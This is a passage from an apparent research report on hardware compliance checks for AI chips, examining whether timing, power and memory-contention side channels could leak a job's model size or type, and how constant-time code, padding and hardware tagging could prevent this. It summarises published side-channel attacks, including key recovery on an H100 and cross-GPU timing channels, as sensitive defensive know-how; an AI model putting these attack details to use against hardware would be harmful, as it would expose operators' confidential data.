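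This matters most for checks that recompute a sample of the job's results. A designer could fix the sample size so that every job required the same number of multiplications, but the numbers being multiplied would still come from the operator's model and data. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. If a 1,200-watt chip divided its power evenly among those units, each would use about 6 watts. If the data changed a unit's power by the same proportion as on the A100, the difference would be about 2.5 watts.

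Real jobs would probably differ much less than that. The A100 experiment compared random numbers with a constant, and the weights of two trained models resemble each other far more than they resemble a constant. A leak seems more likely when one job contains many zeros, for example because the developer has set unimportant weights to zero, or when two jobs store numbers in different formats.

An observer might try to learn the weights themselves. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes an attempt to do this on a microcontroller, a small and simple processor, running a neural network. The attackers first record the chip running networks with known random weights, to learn how each weight affects the recording. They then record it running the target network, whose weights stay fixed, while they vary the input. A guarantee processor that recomputed results would also combine fixed secret weights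 with changing inputs. But it would pick a new random sample each time from a model with billions of weights, so it would rarely reuse the same weights. An attacker would need far more recordings than on a microcontroller that runs the same small network every time.

### When the data changes the running time

The values being multiplied can also affect how long a matrix multiplication takes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports an accidental example from a comparison of two ways of moving data between chips, in which the matrix multiplications ran faster in one test than in the other. The two tests had used different weights, and one had filled its matrices with whatever happened to be in memory. The difference disappeared when both tests used the same kind of weights.

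They then timed multiplications on one Nvidia B300, changing only the values of the weights.

| Weights | Group of eight multiplications | One large multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from a normal distribution | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random sign, same magnitude | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| All the same value | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

A recomputation of fixed size could therefore reveal something about its data to anyone who can time it. The evidence is thin, though, because each figure is the median of five measurements from a single run. The tests also always ran in the same order, so a change in the chip's temperature or clock speed could have affected some tests more than others.

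The developers did not establish the cause. The random data may have used more power, and the chip may have slowed its clock to stay within its power limit. In a separate test, B300 chips at their limit slowed from a median of 1,174 megahertz to 960. The report also describes earlier experiments on an A100, in which the data changed the power by almost 40% but left the running time almost constant. Those experiments used a size chosen to keep the chip from regularly slowing down.

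If the power limit is the cause, a check that recomputed results on the AI chip itself would be exposed, because AI chips often run close to that limit. A guarantee processor with its own power supply and a fixed clock speed should not have this problem, even if its power draw still varied.

### When the job slows the check

A check that shares a chip with the job can also take longer because the job is using the same resources. Monfared and colleagues rely on this in their timing tests. On an Nvidia T4, their cryptographic puzzles took longer when the chip was also running a language model that filled about 2 gigabytes of memory than when it was otherwise idle, and longer still with a model that filled about 9 gigabytes.

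They also tested memory on an H100 by filling 60 gigabytes of it with random data and asking the chip to hash this data at unpredictable times. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the server's main memory. A language model with 72 billion weights pushed some of the data into main memory, and smaller models did not. Although the hashing program did the same work every time, its duration showed whether the model was too big to fit beside the test data.

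This is useful to a verifier trying to detect hidden work, but in a check that should release only a pass or fail, it is a leak that no change to the check's own code could fix. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that any future protocol based on their measurements would have to address privacy.

A separate guarantee processor that read the AI chip's memory would still compete with the job for access to that memory. Its reads might slow down whenever the job moved a lot of data, so the duration of a check that always hashed the same amount could reveal how busy the chip was. The same delays would make it harder to infer a model's size from the check's duration.

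### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers can test this without a finished flexHEG device. Chantasantitam and colleagues have a working prototype on commercially available hardware and plan to release its code. Researchers could add a simple rule to it, such as a limit on the number of operations, and run the same check on an open security processor for comparison.

The main test would use pairs of jobs that both pass the check and differ in only one respect. A pair might be a 7-gigabyte model and a 15-gigabyte model, training and inference on the same model, a busy hour and a quiet one, or an operation list for 8 chips and one for 10,000. For each job, the researchers would record the check's duration, the memory addresses it used and its power draw. If an observer could guess from these recordings which job of a pair had run, with better than the 50% accuracy expected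 from chance, the check would be leaking information about how the two jobs differ.

The set-up in *Guess My Weight* is a good way to record power. The chip sends an electrical signal just before the calculation starts, so the recordings line up, and the equipment records for the same length of time on every run. Researchers using it on compliance checks would have to record for long enough to capture the slowest check, or they would cut off the difference they were looking for.

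They should also run the jobs in random order, which the B300 test did not do. Otherwise, the effect of the chip warming up during the day might be mistaken for a leak. As a control, they could label two identical sets of runs "A" and "B" and confirm that nobody can tell them apart. Testing each check on both an idle chip and a busy one would separate the check's own behaviour from delays the job causes.

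The number of runs needed depends on how small a leak the test must detect. Suppose the average durations for two jobs differ by δ, and random variation has a standard deviation of σ. With n runs of each job, the usual test statistic is t = δ / (σ × √(2/n)). Engineers who test cryptographic chips commonly treat a value above 4.5 as evidence of a leak, which requires n = 2 × (4.5 × σ/δ)². If σ is 1 millisecond and δ is 0.1 milliseconds, each job needs about 4,050 runs. For a one-second check, the 8,100 runs for both jobs would take a little over two hours.

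A check might hide one fact and leak another, so the researchers should choose the pairs before seeing any results. They should include the facts operators most want to protect, and compare a version of the check that stops early with one that always runs to the end. Both versions would give the same verdicts, so any difference in how well an observer could guess the job would come from whether the check stops early.

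## Whether an outsider can measure the difference

A check that takes longer for a bigger model reveals the model's size only to someone who can time it accurately enough. Judging from measurements of other GPU workloads, an outsider's ability to do this depends heavily on their position and on how many timings they can collect.

### What the host sees of an H100

Nvidia's confidential computing mode is probably the closest thing on sale to a protected place to run a compliance check on an AI chip. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine on the server's CPU, and the GPU keeps the customer's data in a protected region of its memory. The hosting company can tap the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU, so the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange and pass it through ordinary memory that the host can also read.

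In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) recorded these exchanges on an H100. Some of them involve the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small core that sets up the chip and manages its resources. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the GSP, among other management cores, to run checks, because it can reach everything in the GPU.

The GSP reads commands from one queue in the shared memory and writes its replies to another. Nvidia's software encrypts each message's contents but not its header, which gives the message's sequence number and length, or the pointers that show which message comes next. When a message takes up more than one block of the queue, its length alone identifies the type of command with high accuracy. The host can easily find the queues by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address, because the table that lists the queues' addresses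 begins this way.

Gu and colleagues also logged all 4,394 memory transfers between the main processor and the GSP during the life of one virtual machine. The transfers ranged from 8 to 4,096 bytes. Up to 256 bytes, size made little difference because most of the time went to the fixed overhead of sending a command, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Gu and colleagues describe this as a potential timing channel but did not build an attack on it. They recommend that Nvidia encrypt the headers and either make the commands take constant time or add random delays.

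A check running on the GSP could read a model's weights without sending them over the PCIe link, so the host would not see the data or the addresses. It would still see when the check started and finished, because the driver's command to begin would move a pointer in one queue and the GSP's reply would move a pointer in the other. The host could measure the check's duration from the time between the two, even if the software encrypted the verdict.

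The GSP could instead start checks on its own timer and release the verdicts on a fixed schedule, which would remove both events. But the GSP also has to answer the driver's ordinary commands. If it answered them more slowly while hashing weights, the host could detect the hashing by timing its answers. Whether it would slow down depends on how Nvidia's closed-source firmware divides the core's time.

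Confidential mode may also reveal a model's size even when no check is running. When a job releases memory, another security core on the GPU erases it in chunks and signals the driver after each one. The host can see these signals and could probably count them to estimate how much memory the job had used. The host can also read a few of the GPU's control registers. Confidential mode makes 99.78% of the register space read as zero, but 1,042 fields still return other values, and Gu and colleagues could not determine what most of them mean. If any of these fields changed during a check, the host would have another way to time it.

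### Timing from the GPU next door

A tenant on the same server can't read those queues, but it can time its own work. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker and a victim separate GPUs with no direct link between them. The attacker's program repeatedly read its own buffer in the server's main memory and timed the reads. When the victim's GPU wrote to main memory, both streams of traffic passed through the same memory controller, and the attacker's reads slowed down.

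The slowdown depended mainly on how many different memory pages the victim touched. At 4 gigabytes a second, a job that kept writing to the same small region barely affected the attacker. A job that spread the same traffic over a large region added 80 nanoseconds to the attacker's typical read, which normally took a little under a microsecond.

The likely cause is the IOMMU, which translates the addresses that devices use into physical locations in memory. It stores recent translations, but a job that touches many pages requires more lookups in main memory, which adds traffic. The signal disappeared when Song and colleagues turned translation off and returned when they turned it back on.

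The slowdown levelled off at about 24 mebibytes (25 megabytes), so it cannot distinguish a 7-gigabyte model from a 70-gigabyte one. Even below that size, it is a crude measure. A classifier that sorted jobs into five size classes got 42% right, compared with 20% for guessing.

The duration of the slowdown revealed more. Song and colleagues ran language models that kept part of their data in main memory and therefore wrote to it steadily while generating text. Longer answers caused longer slowdowns. On one server, the attacker's estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

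That figure counts only the runs in which the attacker's software divided the recording into separate requests, which it failed to do on about a third of fresh runs. Requests less than about a second apart also blurred together. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the models ended their responses on their own. The attack also required the server's memory to be busy, although the attacker could create that load.

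The attack did not work on a production system. Song and colleagues tried it on four configurations of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with LMCache, an add-on that stores intermediate results in main memory. The attacker did no better than chance in any configuration. LMCache wrote in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with gaps between them. In a separate test with artificial traffic, the signal also disappeared when the average rate was below about 2 gigabytes a second.

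A compliance check might be visible in the same way. If the guarantee processor is a card in a PCIe slot that copies the AI chip's memory into main memory before hashing it, the copying would pass through the same controller as a neighbour's reads. Any model larger than 24 mebibytes would cause roughly the same slowdown, but a larger model would cause it for longer. At 10 gigabytes a second, copying a 7-gigabyte model would take 0.7 seconds and a 15-gigabyte model 1.5 seconds. The attacker's program took several hundred readings a second, which is enough to tell the two models apart if it can detect when the copying starts and ends.

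A slower check would be harder for a neighbour to see. The system that Chantasantitam and colleagues built hashes about half a gigabyte a second. Copying at that speed would be well below the 2-gigabyte-a-second floor, so a neighbour might notice nothing. However, a host that could see the check start and finish would have more time to measure.

Nobody has tested any of this on a compliance check, and there are reasons to doubt it would carry over. Song and colleagues got a strong signal only from writes to main memory, while reads had almost no effect. A card that read the AI chip's memory directly might bypass main memory and compete with neighbours only for the PCIe connections. Those connections may not be private either, since Song and colleagues list an earlier attack that used congestion in a PCIe switch. A guarantee processor wired to the chip's memory inside a sealed enclosure would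 share neither main memory nor PCIe connections with other tenants.

Petrie and colleagues allow for an enclosure in which several AI chips share one guarantee processor. If different customers rented those chips, a long check on one customer's job could delay the check on another's, and the second customer could learn something from the delay in its own verdict. Giving each chip a fixed time slot would prevent this if the longest check fitted in the slot.

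Song and colleagues tested two defences. Placing the tenants on different memory controllers cut the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3 nanoseconds. Making the victim always touch 256 mebibytes of memory left the attacker no better than chance at telling large jobs from small ones. The second defence would do little to protect a check that hashes a whole model, because the check would already touch more than 256 mebibytes and the padding does not hide how long the check runs.

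### Sharing the GPU itself

A neighbour could come much closer to measuring the difference if the check ran on the AI chip's main computing units. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, measured how long these units take to fetch data on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Threads run in groups of 32, and the nearest memory has 32 sections, called banks. When several threads in a group need different words from the same bank, they take turns. On the H100, each extra turn adds exactly two clock cycles.

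Han and Talbot used this to recover an encryption key. Their target program looked up values in a table at positions that depended on the key. For each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, they calculated which positions the threads would have read and how long the lookups should have taken. The correct value was the one whose predictions best matched the measured times. With the usual table, they needed 25 million timings on an H100 to recover the whole key. With a table laid out to avoid bank conflicts, they used a second source of delay and needed 1 million.

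A check that looked up each kernel in a table of known kernels could have the same flaw, and the attacker would only have to choose between a few types of job, instead of 256 values for each of 16 bytes. But Han and Talbot took their timings directly from the GPU in a quiet setting, on a server that would encrypt as many messages as the attacker wanted. A compliance check would run when the agreement required it, not whenever the attacker wanted.

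A neighbour on the same GPU might also be able to magnify a small difference. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service lets programs from different users run on a GPU at the same time. Han and Talbot found that, on an A100 or H100, one program could flood a computing unit with reads and delay each of another program's reads by up to about 32,768 cycles, or about 19 microseconds at 1.7 gigahertz. They present this as a way to sabotage a rival's work, and it slowed one matrix multiplication on the H100 by a factor of 563. If a check made one extra read for training jobs, the same flood could stretch a difference of a few dozen cycles to many microseconds. Nobody has tried this on a check, and Nvidia's option of giving each tenant its own computing units would prevent it.

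Taking accurate clocks away from tenants would not be a complete defence. *Memory Disorder* (Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no clock. Modern processors sometimes carry out memory operations out of program order, and they do so more often when the memory system is busy. The attacker repeatedly runs a tiny test program and counts how often this happens. On an Apple M3 GPU, the attacker could tell from the counts which of five common neural networks a neighbour was running.

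The same technique gave reliable signals in only 2.8% of trials on an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4070, which by default runs programs from different users one after another. Siddens and colleagues saw much stronger signals in a few pilot runs with the Multi-Process Service turned on.

### Why laboratory success rates can mislead

Researchers usually report how well their attacks work in conditions they chose themselves. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer, 2026) reviewed 83 papers on such attacks from leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. Of the 81 papers for which noise was relevant, 30 did not measure how well the attack worked despite it, and 21 did so only partly. Fourteen papers reported tests only in highly controlled or simplified conditions, for example with the processor's clock speed fixed or whole cores reserved. Of the 70 papers for which the number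 of samples mattered, 30 did not fully report it.

Song and colleagues report their failures in detail, which shows how much conditions can matter. The 80-nanosecond shift came from artificial traffic, while a real language model on the same machine shifted the attacker's reads by only about 6 nanoseconds.

An attacker in the field also has to find the check before measuring it. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, the victim was busy in 76% of the half-second windows. By contrast, a one-second check that ran every hour would be active 0.03% of the time. A detector that examined every second and raised a false alarm in 1% of them would produce about 36 false alarms for every real check. Designers who fix the schedule to hide a job's progress make the check easier to observe, because the attacker would know when to look.

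Laboratory results can also understate a leak, since a first attempt is rarely the best one. Siddens and colleagues could send at most 16 bits a second between two cooperating programs with their general method. After studying how one Intel processor's cache affected the order of memory operations, they estimated that nearly 30,000 might be possible. Similarly, the attack tried against vLLM failed, but a better one might work.

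### How many observations an outsider needs

Suppose a check takes 10 microseconds longer for training than for inference, and random delays make each timing vary by about 1 millisecond. An outsider can learn almost nothing from a single timing. Averaging n timings divides the noise by √n, so 10,000 timings reduce it by a factor of 100, to 10 microseconds, the same size as the difference.

An observer who already knew the average time for each type of job, and picked the one closer to the average of n timings, would be wrong with probability Φ(−δ√n / 2σ), where δ is the difference between the two known averages, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 timings, the error rate is still 31%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 108,000.

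Checks may be too rare to supply these numbers. The table shows how long an observer would have to wait if only one chip were checked.

| How often the check runs | Time to collect 10,000 timings | Time to collect 108,000 timings |
|---|---|---|
| Every second | 2.8 hours | 30 hours |
| Every minute | 7 days | 75 days |
| Every hour | 14 months | 12 years |
| Every day | 27 years | 296 years |

The secret also has to stay the same while the outsider collects timings. A large training run may keep a chip on the same type of work for weeks or months, but not for 12 years. An attack like Han and Talbot's that needs a million timings would take 114 years of hourly checks.

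Noise doesn't hide a large difference. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured a gap of over 12 seconds between hashing a 7-gigabyte model and a 15-gigabyte one. That is 12,000 times the noise assumed here, so one timing would be enough to tell the two apart. One timing would also be enough for a check that searches a log for a weight update and stops when it finds one, if the search can take anything up to a third of a second. Noise is more likely to hide small differences, such as an extra branch or a comparison that runs a few instructions longer.

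A cluster can also supply the repeated measurements that a single chip cannot. If 10,000 chips work on the same job and each runs an hourly check, they produce 10,000 timings in the first hour. A hosting company could collect and average them all, as could a verifier that received a separate verdict from every chip, as long as the delays on different chips were independent. Combining a cluster's verdicts into one would therefore make averaging harder for the verifier, and would also hide the number of chips. A neighbouring tenant would see only the checks on its own server.

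A verifier that could demand checks at will would have the same advantage, so an agreement might need to limit how often it checks. The host might also be able to force repetition. Gu and colleagues found that the host could alter the unprotected pointers in the GSP's queues to repeat, reorder or skip commands. If a repeated command reran a check, the host could gather timings as fast as the GSP could run the checks. They did not test this, and the GSP might reject the repeated command.

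Averaging reduces only noise that varies randomly from one reading to the next. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's normal read time drifted by 250 to 400 nanoseconds over a minute, several times the 80-nanosecond signal, and taking more readings would not remove that drift. The researchers cancelled it by measuring the two kinds of job back to back and comparing each pair. A real attacker cannot make the victim switch jobs, so it can only compare each check with the moments just before and after.

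Distance adds noise as well. Moghimi and colleagues needed about 35 times as many signatures to attack Intel's security chip through a VPN as they did from the same computer. The number of observations needed grows with the square of the noise, so an outsider whose timings are ten times noisier needs 100 times as many.

### Seeing the check's power draw

The guarantee processor's power use is small compared with the AI chip's. If it matched one of a Blackwell chip's 192 computing units, it would draw perhaps 6 watts, or 0.5% of the chip's 1,200 watts. A simpler processor that only hashed data and added up counts would probably need less, and a management core on the AI chip even less.

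On a shared supply, variation in the job's power use would mostly hide this signal. Suppose, for illustration, that the chip's average power varies by 50 watts from one second to the next and that the check lasts one second. An observer would need to average about 70 checks to reduce the noise to 6 watts and detect that a check was running, which is not secret if the agreement requires checks. Detecting a 2.5-watt difference between two jobs' checks would take at least 400 checks, or 17 days of hourly checks. Reducing the chance of error to 5%, as in the timing example, would take about six months.

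The difference would be much easier to measure if the guarantee processor had its own power supply. A meter on a 6-watt device could detect a change of a tenth of a watt in a single reading, and would show when each check started and stopped. Several of the easiest designs to deploy would have this weakness. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging the processor into a spare PCIe slot, or building it into a replacement network card or server-management module, and a host could put a meter between any of these and the server. The processor's power use would be much harder to single out if it shared an enclosure and a power cable with the AI chip, but only while the chip was busy.

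The chip might be idle because it is between jobs or because the check has frozen it, as in Shavit's proposal. If the check froze it, the chip's power would fall by hundreds of watts, far more than the guarantee processor could add, and the length of the dip would show how long the check took.

If the rest of the cluster had to wait for the frozen chip, as Shavit warns, the dip in power would be far larger. With 10,000 chips each drawing 500 watts less, the building's power draw would drop by 5 megawatts. Someone reading the electricity meter could then time a check on a single chip without access to the server.

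The freeze could be much shorter if the chip had room for a second copy of its weights. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, so it could copy 40 gigabytes in about 30 milliseconds, then restart the job while the guarantee processor hashes the copy. But 40 gigabytes is half the memory of the H100 that Gu and colleagues tested, and developers usually want that space for the job.

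## Whether constant-time checks are practical on AI accelerators

For decades, cryptographers have written programs that behave almost identically whatever secrets they handle. These programs mostly protect keys of a few dozen bytes, whereas a compliance check would handle many gigabytes, and the amount of data may itself be secret.

### The rules of constant-time code

*FSLH* (Blanco, Ducruet and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual constant-time discipline. The programmer labels each input as public or secret. Secrets must not affect which branch the program takes or which memory address it uses, and they must not be operands of an instruction whose duration depends on its operands, such as division on many processors.

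The first two rules can be tested exactly by running the program twice with the same public inputs but different secrets, and recording every branch it takes and every address it touches. The program passes if the two records match for every possible pair of secrets. Its running time can still vary with the public inputs, so the name "constant-time" is slightly misleading.

Suppose a check compares the 32-byte fingerprint of a model with that of an approved model. The obvious routine stops at the first byte that differs:

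```
function same_fingerprint(a, b):
    for i from 0 to 31:
        if a[i] != b[i]:
            return false
    return true
```

Its duration shows how many bytes matched before the first difference. A constant-time version has no early exit:

```
function same_fingerprint(a, b):
    difference = 0
    for i from 0 to 31:
        difference = difference OR (a[i] XOR b[i])
    return difference == 0
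```

The XOR of two bytes is zero only when they are equal. OR never clears a bit that is already set, so `difference` ends at zero only if all 32 bytes matched. The loop runs 32 times whatever the fingerprints contain.

With a list of 1,000 approved models, the check would have to compare the fingerprint with all 1,000, because stopping at a match would show which model it had found. To look up a row in a table, it would likewise read every row, multiply the wanted row by one and the others by zero, and add the results.

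A constant-time check must also run the same way whether it passes or fails. In *Hardware-Assisted Defenses for Data Integrity and Confidentiality* (ElAtali, 2025), a program that decrypts secret data may not branch on whether the decryption worked. It must continue either way and return a flag with the result. Similarly, a compliance check that found a forbidden operation in the third entry of a log would have to read the rest of the log. It also could not crash on a malformed entry, because anyone waiting for the verdict would notice its absence.

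### When the length is the secret

Both loops above run 32 times because a fingerprint always has 32 bytes. Cryptographic code usually treats the length of a longer message as public, which is reasonable when anyone can see how long the encrypted message is. ElAtali's system for processing hidden data also lets a program handling the data learn the length of the data but nothing else.

The main secret in a compliance check may be a length, such as the size of a model, the number of programs a chip ran or the number of chips in a cluster. A programmer who labelled that length as public out of habit could follow every constant-time rule and still reveal it.

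If the length is labelled secret, the loop cannot stop after the last weight, because constant-time rules forbid branching on a secret. It must always run for as long as the largest possible input would need, and process padding exactly as it processes real data.

An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. If a guarantee processor always hashed all of it at 10 gigabytes a second, the speed assumed earlier, every check would take 14 seconds. An hourly check would occupy the processor 0.4% of the time, whether the chip held a 7-gigabyte model or a 140-gigabyte one. The table extends this estimate to the other data a check might read. It assumes a log with room for 50 programs a second, 20 microseconds to examine each entry, and one merge of the operation counts every second.

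| Data the check reads | Fixed amount of work | Time per hour | Share of the guarantee processor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's whole memory | 141 GB | 14 s | 0.4% |
| An hour's log, padded to full length | 180,000 entries | 3.6 s | 0.1% |
| A 64-row table, read in full for each entry | 737 MB | 0.07 s | 0.002% |
| Operation counts, padded to a million chips | 3,600 merges of 10 ms | 36 s | 1% |

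The memory figure depends heavily on hashing speed. Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype needed two seconds per gigabyte, and at that rate a full scan would take nearly five minutes, or about 8% of an hour. A practical design would therefore need a dedicated hashing circuit.

A constant-time scan of live memory would also need the memory to stay unchanged while it runs. A training run updates its weights about once a second, so a 14-second scan would mix old weights with new ones. Pausing the chip during the scan would prevent this. If every chip paused at the same moment, the cluster would lose 0.4% of its working time. If 10,000 chips took turns while the others waited, one round of checks would take 39 hours. Pausing all the chips together would cause a large dip in the building's power draw, but the dip would last 14 seconds whatever job was running.

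### Padding that gives itself away

A full-memory scan could still reveal the model's size through its power draw. Bhalachandra and colleagues found that a chip draws much less power when its data hardly changes from one step to the next, and a hashing circuit might behave similarly. Suppose a 70-gigabyte model sits at the start of the memory, the rest holds zeros, and the scan reads 10 gigabytes per second. If the scan's power fell after seven seconds, an observer could infer that the model ended at 70 gigabytes.

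Filling the unused memory with random bytes should prevent this. The chip would have to fill the whole memory before loading the job, because filling only the leftover space would take longer for a smaller model. It would also have to refill any memory the job released. Nvidia's confidential computing mode already erases released memory, but erasing leaves a constant value there, and the padding needs to be random.

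The operation counts are harder to pad. Merging a million-entry list takes 10 milliseconds at the speed assumed earlier, so a device could merge at most 100 such lists a second. Chips in a training run might exchange data more often than that, in which case their data would have to wait for the merge to finish.

Designers could compromise by rounding the list's length up to one of six sizes: 10 entries, 100, 1,000 and so on up to a million. An observer would then learn at most log2(6), or about 2.6 bits, from the length. But the number of bits is a poor guide to the harm. Rounding would hide whether a cluster had 4,000 chips or 9,000, but an observer could still tell a group of eight chips answering questions from a 10,000-chip training run, because their lists would round to different sizes. The sizes should therefore depend on which jobs the operator wants to make indistinguishable.

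### Which calculations have a fixed schedule

Multiplying dense matrices, which are stored in full with every element treated alike, suits constant-time code unusually well because multiplying an n × m matrix by an m × p matrix takes n × m × p multiplications, whatever numbers the matrices hold. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) explain in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that chips designed specifically for neural networks usually follow a schedule set in advance, without conditional branches. Even operations that would need a branch on an ordinary processor, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, can have their own circuit that always takes the same number of cycles.

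The schedule still depends on the shapes of the matrices. Lee and colleagues note that only coarse information remains visible on such chips, such as how many cycles each layer takes. Traffic to main memory also shows where one layer ends and the next begins, because each layer writes results that the following layer reads. An operator may want a compliance check to hide these patterns, even though they would be little help to someone trying to steal individual weights.

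Even with a fixed sample, the running time of a check that recomputes part of a job would vary with the model, because recomputing one number in a matrix product means multiplying a row of one matrix by a column of the other, and models differ in the length of these rows and columns. The check could pad every row and column to, for example, 32,768 elements. Recomputing 1,000 numbers would then always take about 33 million multiplications, which is little work even for a modest processor.

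Some jobs fit this pattern badly:

- **Sparse data.** Many chips and programs skip multiplications by zero. If 90% of a matrix is zeros, this can save up to 90% of the work, but the time then shows how many zeros there were. A constant-time check has to give up the saving.
- **Mixture-of-experts models.** If a model sends each piece of text through two of its eight parts, a check that wanted to hide the choice would have to recompute all eight, at four times the cost.
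- **Loops that depend on the data.** A language model that reviews logs may write a short answer or a long one. Hiding this would mean always giving it the same amount of text to read and always making it write the maximum length.

### Machine learning that ignores its data

A data-oblivious program performs the same operations on the same addresses whatever its data contains. Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues wrote such programs for Intel's SGX enclaves (*Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*, 2016). Their setting resembles a treaty, since several organisations want a joint result from their data without showing that data to each other.

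Ohrimenko and colleagues covered five kinds of machine learning, including neural networks and decision trees. They report overheads several orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier systems that relied on cryptography alone. Their comparison shows that enclaves hide access patterns with less overhead than multi-party cryptography, which is a very slow baseline.

The choice of method matters for a check that classifies jobs. A neural network of fixed size performs almost the same steps on every input. In a decision tree, the result of each test determines the next test. With ten levels, an ordinary program reads 10 of the tree's 1,023 tests, while a simple oblivious version reads all 1,023 because it reads every test on each level. Someone designing Petrie and Aarne's automated scanner might therefore prefer a small neural network to a decision tree, even if the tree were slightly more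 accurate.

### Hardware that enforces the rules

Enforcing constant-time rules in the processor is more reliable than relying on programmers to follow them. ElAtali's design, BliMe, tags secret data and everything calculated from it. If tagged data is about to determine a branch or a memory address, the processor stops the program.

A prototype of BliMe ran standard benchmarks 23% slower than an unmodified processor. ElAtali attributes most of the slowdown to inefficient tag fetching, and the overhead fell to 8% in a simulation with smaller fetches.

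Dolma extends the idea to Gemmini, an open-source accelerator that multiplies matrices on a grid of small arithmetic units. Adding tracking logic to every unit would take a lot of extra hardware. Because data moves through the grid on a fixed schedule, Dolma instead computes the tag for each row of results in advance and sends it along a separate path, timed to arrive with the row.

ElAtali tested Dolma by classifying 100 images with ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. Dolma ran 4.4% to 6.5% slower than the unmodified accelerator, depending on grid size, and its estimated power consumption was 12% to 17% higher. A machine-checked proof covers a simplified model of the design. The hardware ran on a reprogrammable chip at 50 megahertz, with a grid of at most 32 × 32 units, so the overhead on a commercial AI chip could be quite different.

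A guarantee processor with a small accelerator like this could recompute a job's arithmetic with much less risk of a programming mistake leaking the weights. It would need one exception to BliMe's rules, which let secret results leave only when encrypted for the data's owner. A verdict depends on secret data but must be readable by the verifier, so reviewers would have to examine the code that releases it very carefully. The check would also still need padding, because the tags would not hide the length of the data.

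GPUs are a harder case because programs on them can branch freely. ElAtali notes that an accelerator that skips zeros, or lets data determine which instructions run, would have to turn those features off for secret data. The thesis is more optimistic about memory inside the GPU's package, where it suggests programs could use secret addresses without timing differences that an attacker could see. But Han and Talbot recovered a key on an H100 using delays in the memory nearest the computing units, which casts doubt on this for Nvidia's chips. A constant-time GPU program should probably avoid secret addresses everywhere.

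### What processors promise about timing

Even a perfectly written program runs in constant time only if its instructions take the same time for all values, and programmers long had to assume this or test for it. Lee and colleagues mention microcontrollers on which floating-point arithmetic takes longer for some values than for others. Chip designers have since begun to promise explicitly that instruction timing does not depend on the data.

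Newer Arm processors have a data-independent timing (DIT) setting that makes a published list of instructions take the same time whatever values they handle. Intel's counterpart is data operand independent timing mode (DOITM), which software can switch on only with operating-system privileges. A check inside an enclave would therefore need some assurance that a hostile host had not left DOITM off.

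RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, has an optional extension called Zkt. Designers who claim to support it guarantee fixed timing for a list of instructions that includes multiplication but not division. Zkt is the most relevant guarantee for compliance checks because OpenTitan and Caliptra use RISC-V cores, and the GSP, the management core that Gu and colleagues studied on the H100, is also RISC-V. Nvidia does not appear to publish a similar guarantee for the units that do a GPU's main calculations. Tests on the B300, where matrix multiplications took longer for random weights than for zeros, suggest that Nvidia could not easily give one.

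### How constant-time code has failed

Compilers can break constant-time code. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and looks for faster ways to get the same answer, and it normally has no information showing that the programmer avoided a branch on purpose. In 2024 the researcher Antoon Purnal found that some versions of Clang, a widely used compiler, added a secret-dependent branch when compiling the reference code for Kyber, a new encryption standard. Purnal's attack recovered a secret key in under ten minutes. Reviewers from rival states would therefore have to inspect the machine code of a compliance check as well as its source.

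Hertzbleed, an attack published in 2022, recovered keys from correctly written and compiled constant-time code by timing a server's replies over a network. It exploited the slowdown suspected in the B300 tests, in which a processor lowers its clock speed when the data it handles draws more power. The same instructions can therefore take the same number of cycles but a different amount of time. Guarantees about cycle counts, such as DIT or Zkt, don't cover this. Fixing the clock speed low enough that the processor never reaches its power limit would prevent it.

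In 2024 Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *GoFetch*, broke constant-time programs on Apple's M-series processors, including OpenSSL's key exchange and Kyber. To predict which data a program will need next, these processors examine values in memory and, if one looks like an address, fetch whatever is stored there, according to the attack's website. The processor can therefore use a secret as an address even when the program never does. Someone later found a setting that turns the feature off on the M1 and M2, although Apple's operating system did not support it at the time.

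Such a feature could misinterpret any of the billions of values that a compliance check loads when it reads every weight in memory. Running the check on a processor without the feature avoids this problem. Small security cores generally lack these predictors and are slow as a result, but the estimates above allow for the lower speed if a separate circuit does the hashing.

Encrypted memory can also undo constant-time code, as the attack on AMD's Zen 5 processors showed. *Software Defenses against CPU Side-Channels* (Wichelmann, 2024) describes Cipherfix, a tool that rewrites compiled programs to resist this. It adds a fresh random value to sensitive data each time the program writes it to memory, so equal values no longer produce equal ciphertexts.

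### Secrets in discarded work

Transient-execution attacks add a further requirement. Suppose a check receives a number i from outside, confirms that i is smaller than the size of a table, reads entry i, and uses the result to choose an address in a second table. This obeys the constant-time rules if i and the first table are public.

An attacker can still exploit code that tests a number's size before using it to look up a table entry. The attacker sends many valid numbers, which trains the processor to predict that the size test will pass, and then sends a number that is far too large. The processor predicts that the test will pass, reads past the end of the table into secret data, and uses the secret to choose an address in a second table. As in Foreshadow, the processor discards the results, but the address leaves a trace in the cache.

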